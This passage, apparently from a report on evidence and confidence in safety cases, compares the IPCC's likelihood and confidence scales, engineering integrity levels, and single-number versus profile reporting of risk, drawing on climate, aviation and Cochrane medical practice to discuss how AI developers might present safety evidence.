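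Using two scales together can be confusing. The IPCC's 2013 report gave, with high confidence, a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C for the eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubled. It called warming above 6 °C very unlikely, with medium confidence. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, so the first statement implies, presumably with high confidence, that the chance of more than 6 °C is at most about a third. It is unclear how the same outcome can have both high and medium confidence.

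Some philosophers have proposed reconciling the statements by attaching a confidence level to each probability range. Scientists can then have high confidence that the chance is below a third and medium confidence that it is below a tenth. A safety reviewer might likewise have medium confidence that the probability of danger is between 0.2 and 0.8 per cent, and high confidence only that it is between 0.1 and 2 per cent. If mistakes would be very serious, she could require the high-confidence range to lie below the threshold, and this system would fail that requirement. She would reach a yes-or-no decision without merging the scales, though someone would have to choose how much confidence to require.

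Future Earth's *Medium confusion* argues that the IPCC's overlapping scales for evidence, agreement, confidence and likelihood are hard to follow, and that readers turn such words into widely different numbers. Mastrandrea and colleagues acknowledge evidence that people may interpret the same word differently depending on how bad the outcome would be. A reader might be reassured that a catastrophe was "unlikely", though on the IPCC's scale that word allows a probability of up to 33 per cent. The lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", is too broad for many safety decisions. It covers probabilities from zero to 1 per cent, so a system with a 0.8 per cent chance of being dangerous would get the same label as one with a one in ten million chance.

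### Integrity levels in engineering

Engineers often rank the parts of a system by how carefully people must develop and check them. Bloomfield and Rushby give three examples, each listed from the most demanding level to the least: A to E for software in commercial aircraft, 4 to 1 for programmable electronic systems, and D to A for cars. Level A is therefore the strictest for aircraft software but the least strict of the four for cars.

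The levels reflect how much harm a failure could cause. For aircraft software, level A applies where a failure could be catastrophic and level E where it would not affect safety. Developers have to test and document level A software much more thoroughly, so more effort goes where failures would do the most harm. Assigning levels requires ranking only the possible harms, which is easier to agree on than a ranking of evidence.

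People assign the integrity level before most of the evidence exists, so it describes how much rigour the software requires, not what the tests found. A high level is therefore not proof that the software is safe. OpenAI's High and Critical capability levels similarly determine which safeguards a model needs.

In Assurance 2.0, an argument about a low-risk component still has to be logically sound, but engineers may lower the thresholds for its evidence to save money. Bloomfield and Rushby think numbers are particularly useful for this decision, because a probability helps engineers judge how much confidence they give up for the money they save. The engineers are comparing versions of one argument, so they don't need a scale for all evidence.

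### One number or a profile?

A decision-maker can check a single number against a threshold, and critics can say how much they disagree with it. But Bloomfield and Rushby report that practitioners in several studies showed little enthusiasm for such numbers. Some doubted that a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number", or that the methods produced trustworthy results.

False precision can change the decision. If the evidence supports only a range from 0.4 to 3 per cent, a developer who reports a best estimate of 0.9 per cent passes, even though the evidence leaves open whether the true figure is below the threshold. A word such as "low" would avoid the false precision, but nobody could compare it with the threshold. The verbal grades in the review of DeepMind's safety case had the same drawback.

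Reporting a single number also lets people choose the most flattering one. In a low-risk group of passengers, compression stockings reduce symptomless clots from 10 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. A manufacturer could advertise a 90 per cent reduction, while a sceptic could point out that 991 passengers in 1,000 get no benefit of this kind. Schünemann and colleagues want summary tables to include both the relative and the absolute effect. Mastrandrea and colleagues give similar advice about framing, such as reporting both the chance of dying and the chance of surviving. A safety case could report both the share of doubt that a test removed and the change in percentage points.

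If a system's approval depends on a number, developers also have a reason to raise that number without improving the system. They could raise an average by splitting their best-supported subclaim into ten, or raise a total by repeating an easy test.

A profile, which describes the confirmation, reliability and quantity of the evidence separately, makes these tricks easier to spot. But it leaves the weighing to the reader, who may do it badly or without explaining how. The raters in Mustafa and colleagues' study agreed poorly when they relied on overall impressions, and the experts did no better than the students. Decision-makers who get a profile without rules for using it may well disagree just as much.

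Cochrane, the medical network that publishes Schünemann and colleagues' guidance, uses tables that show the grade of the evidence next to the size of the effect and the number of participants. Reviewers have to explain any grade below high. Busy readers can act on the grade, and anyone who doubts it can check the reasons.

A profile can still make a developer's evidence look stronger than it is if the developer chooses what to include. Cochrane reviewers first list the outcomes that matter to patients, and they keep a row in the table for each important outcome even when the studies can't provide an estimate. A developer could do the same in a safety case by listing the dangerous abilities before testing and leaving a visible gap for any it did not test.
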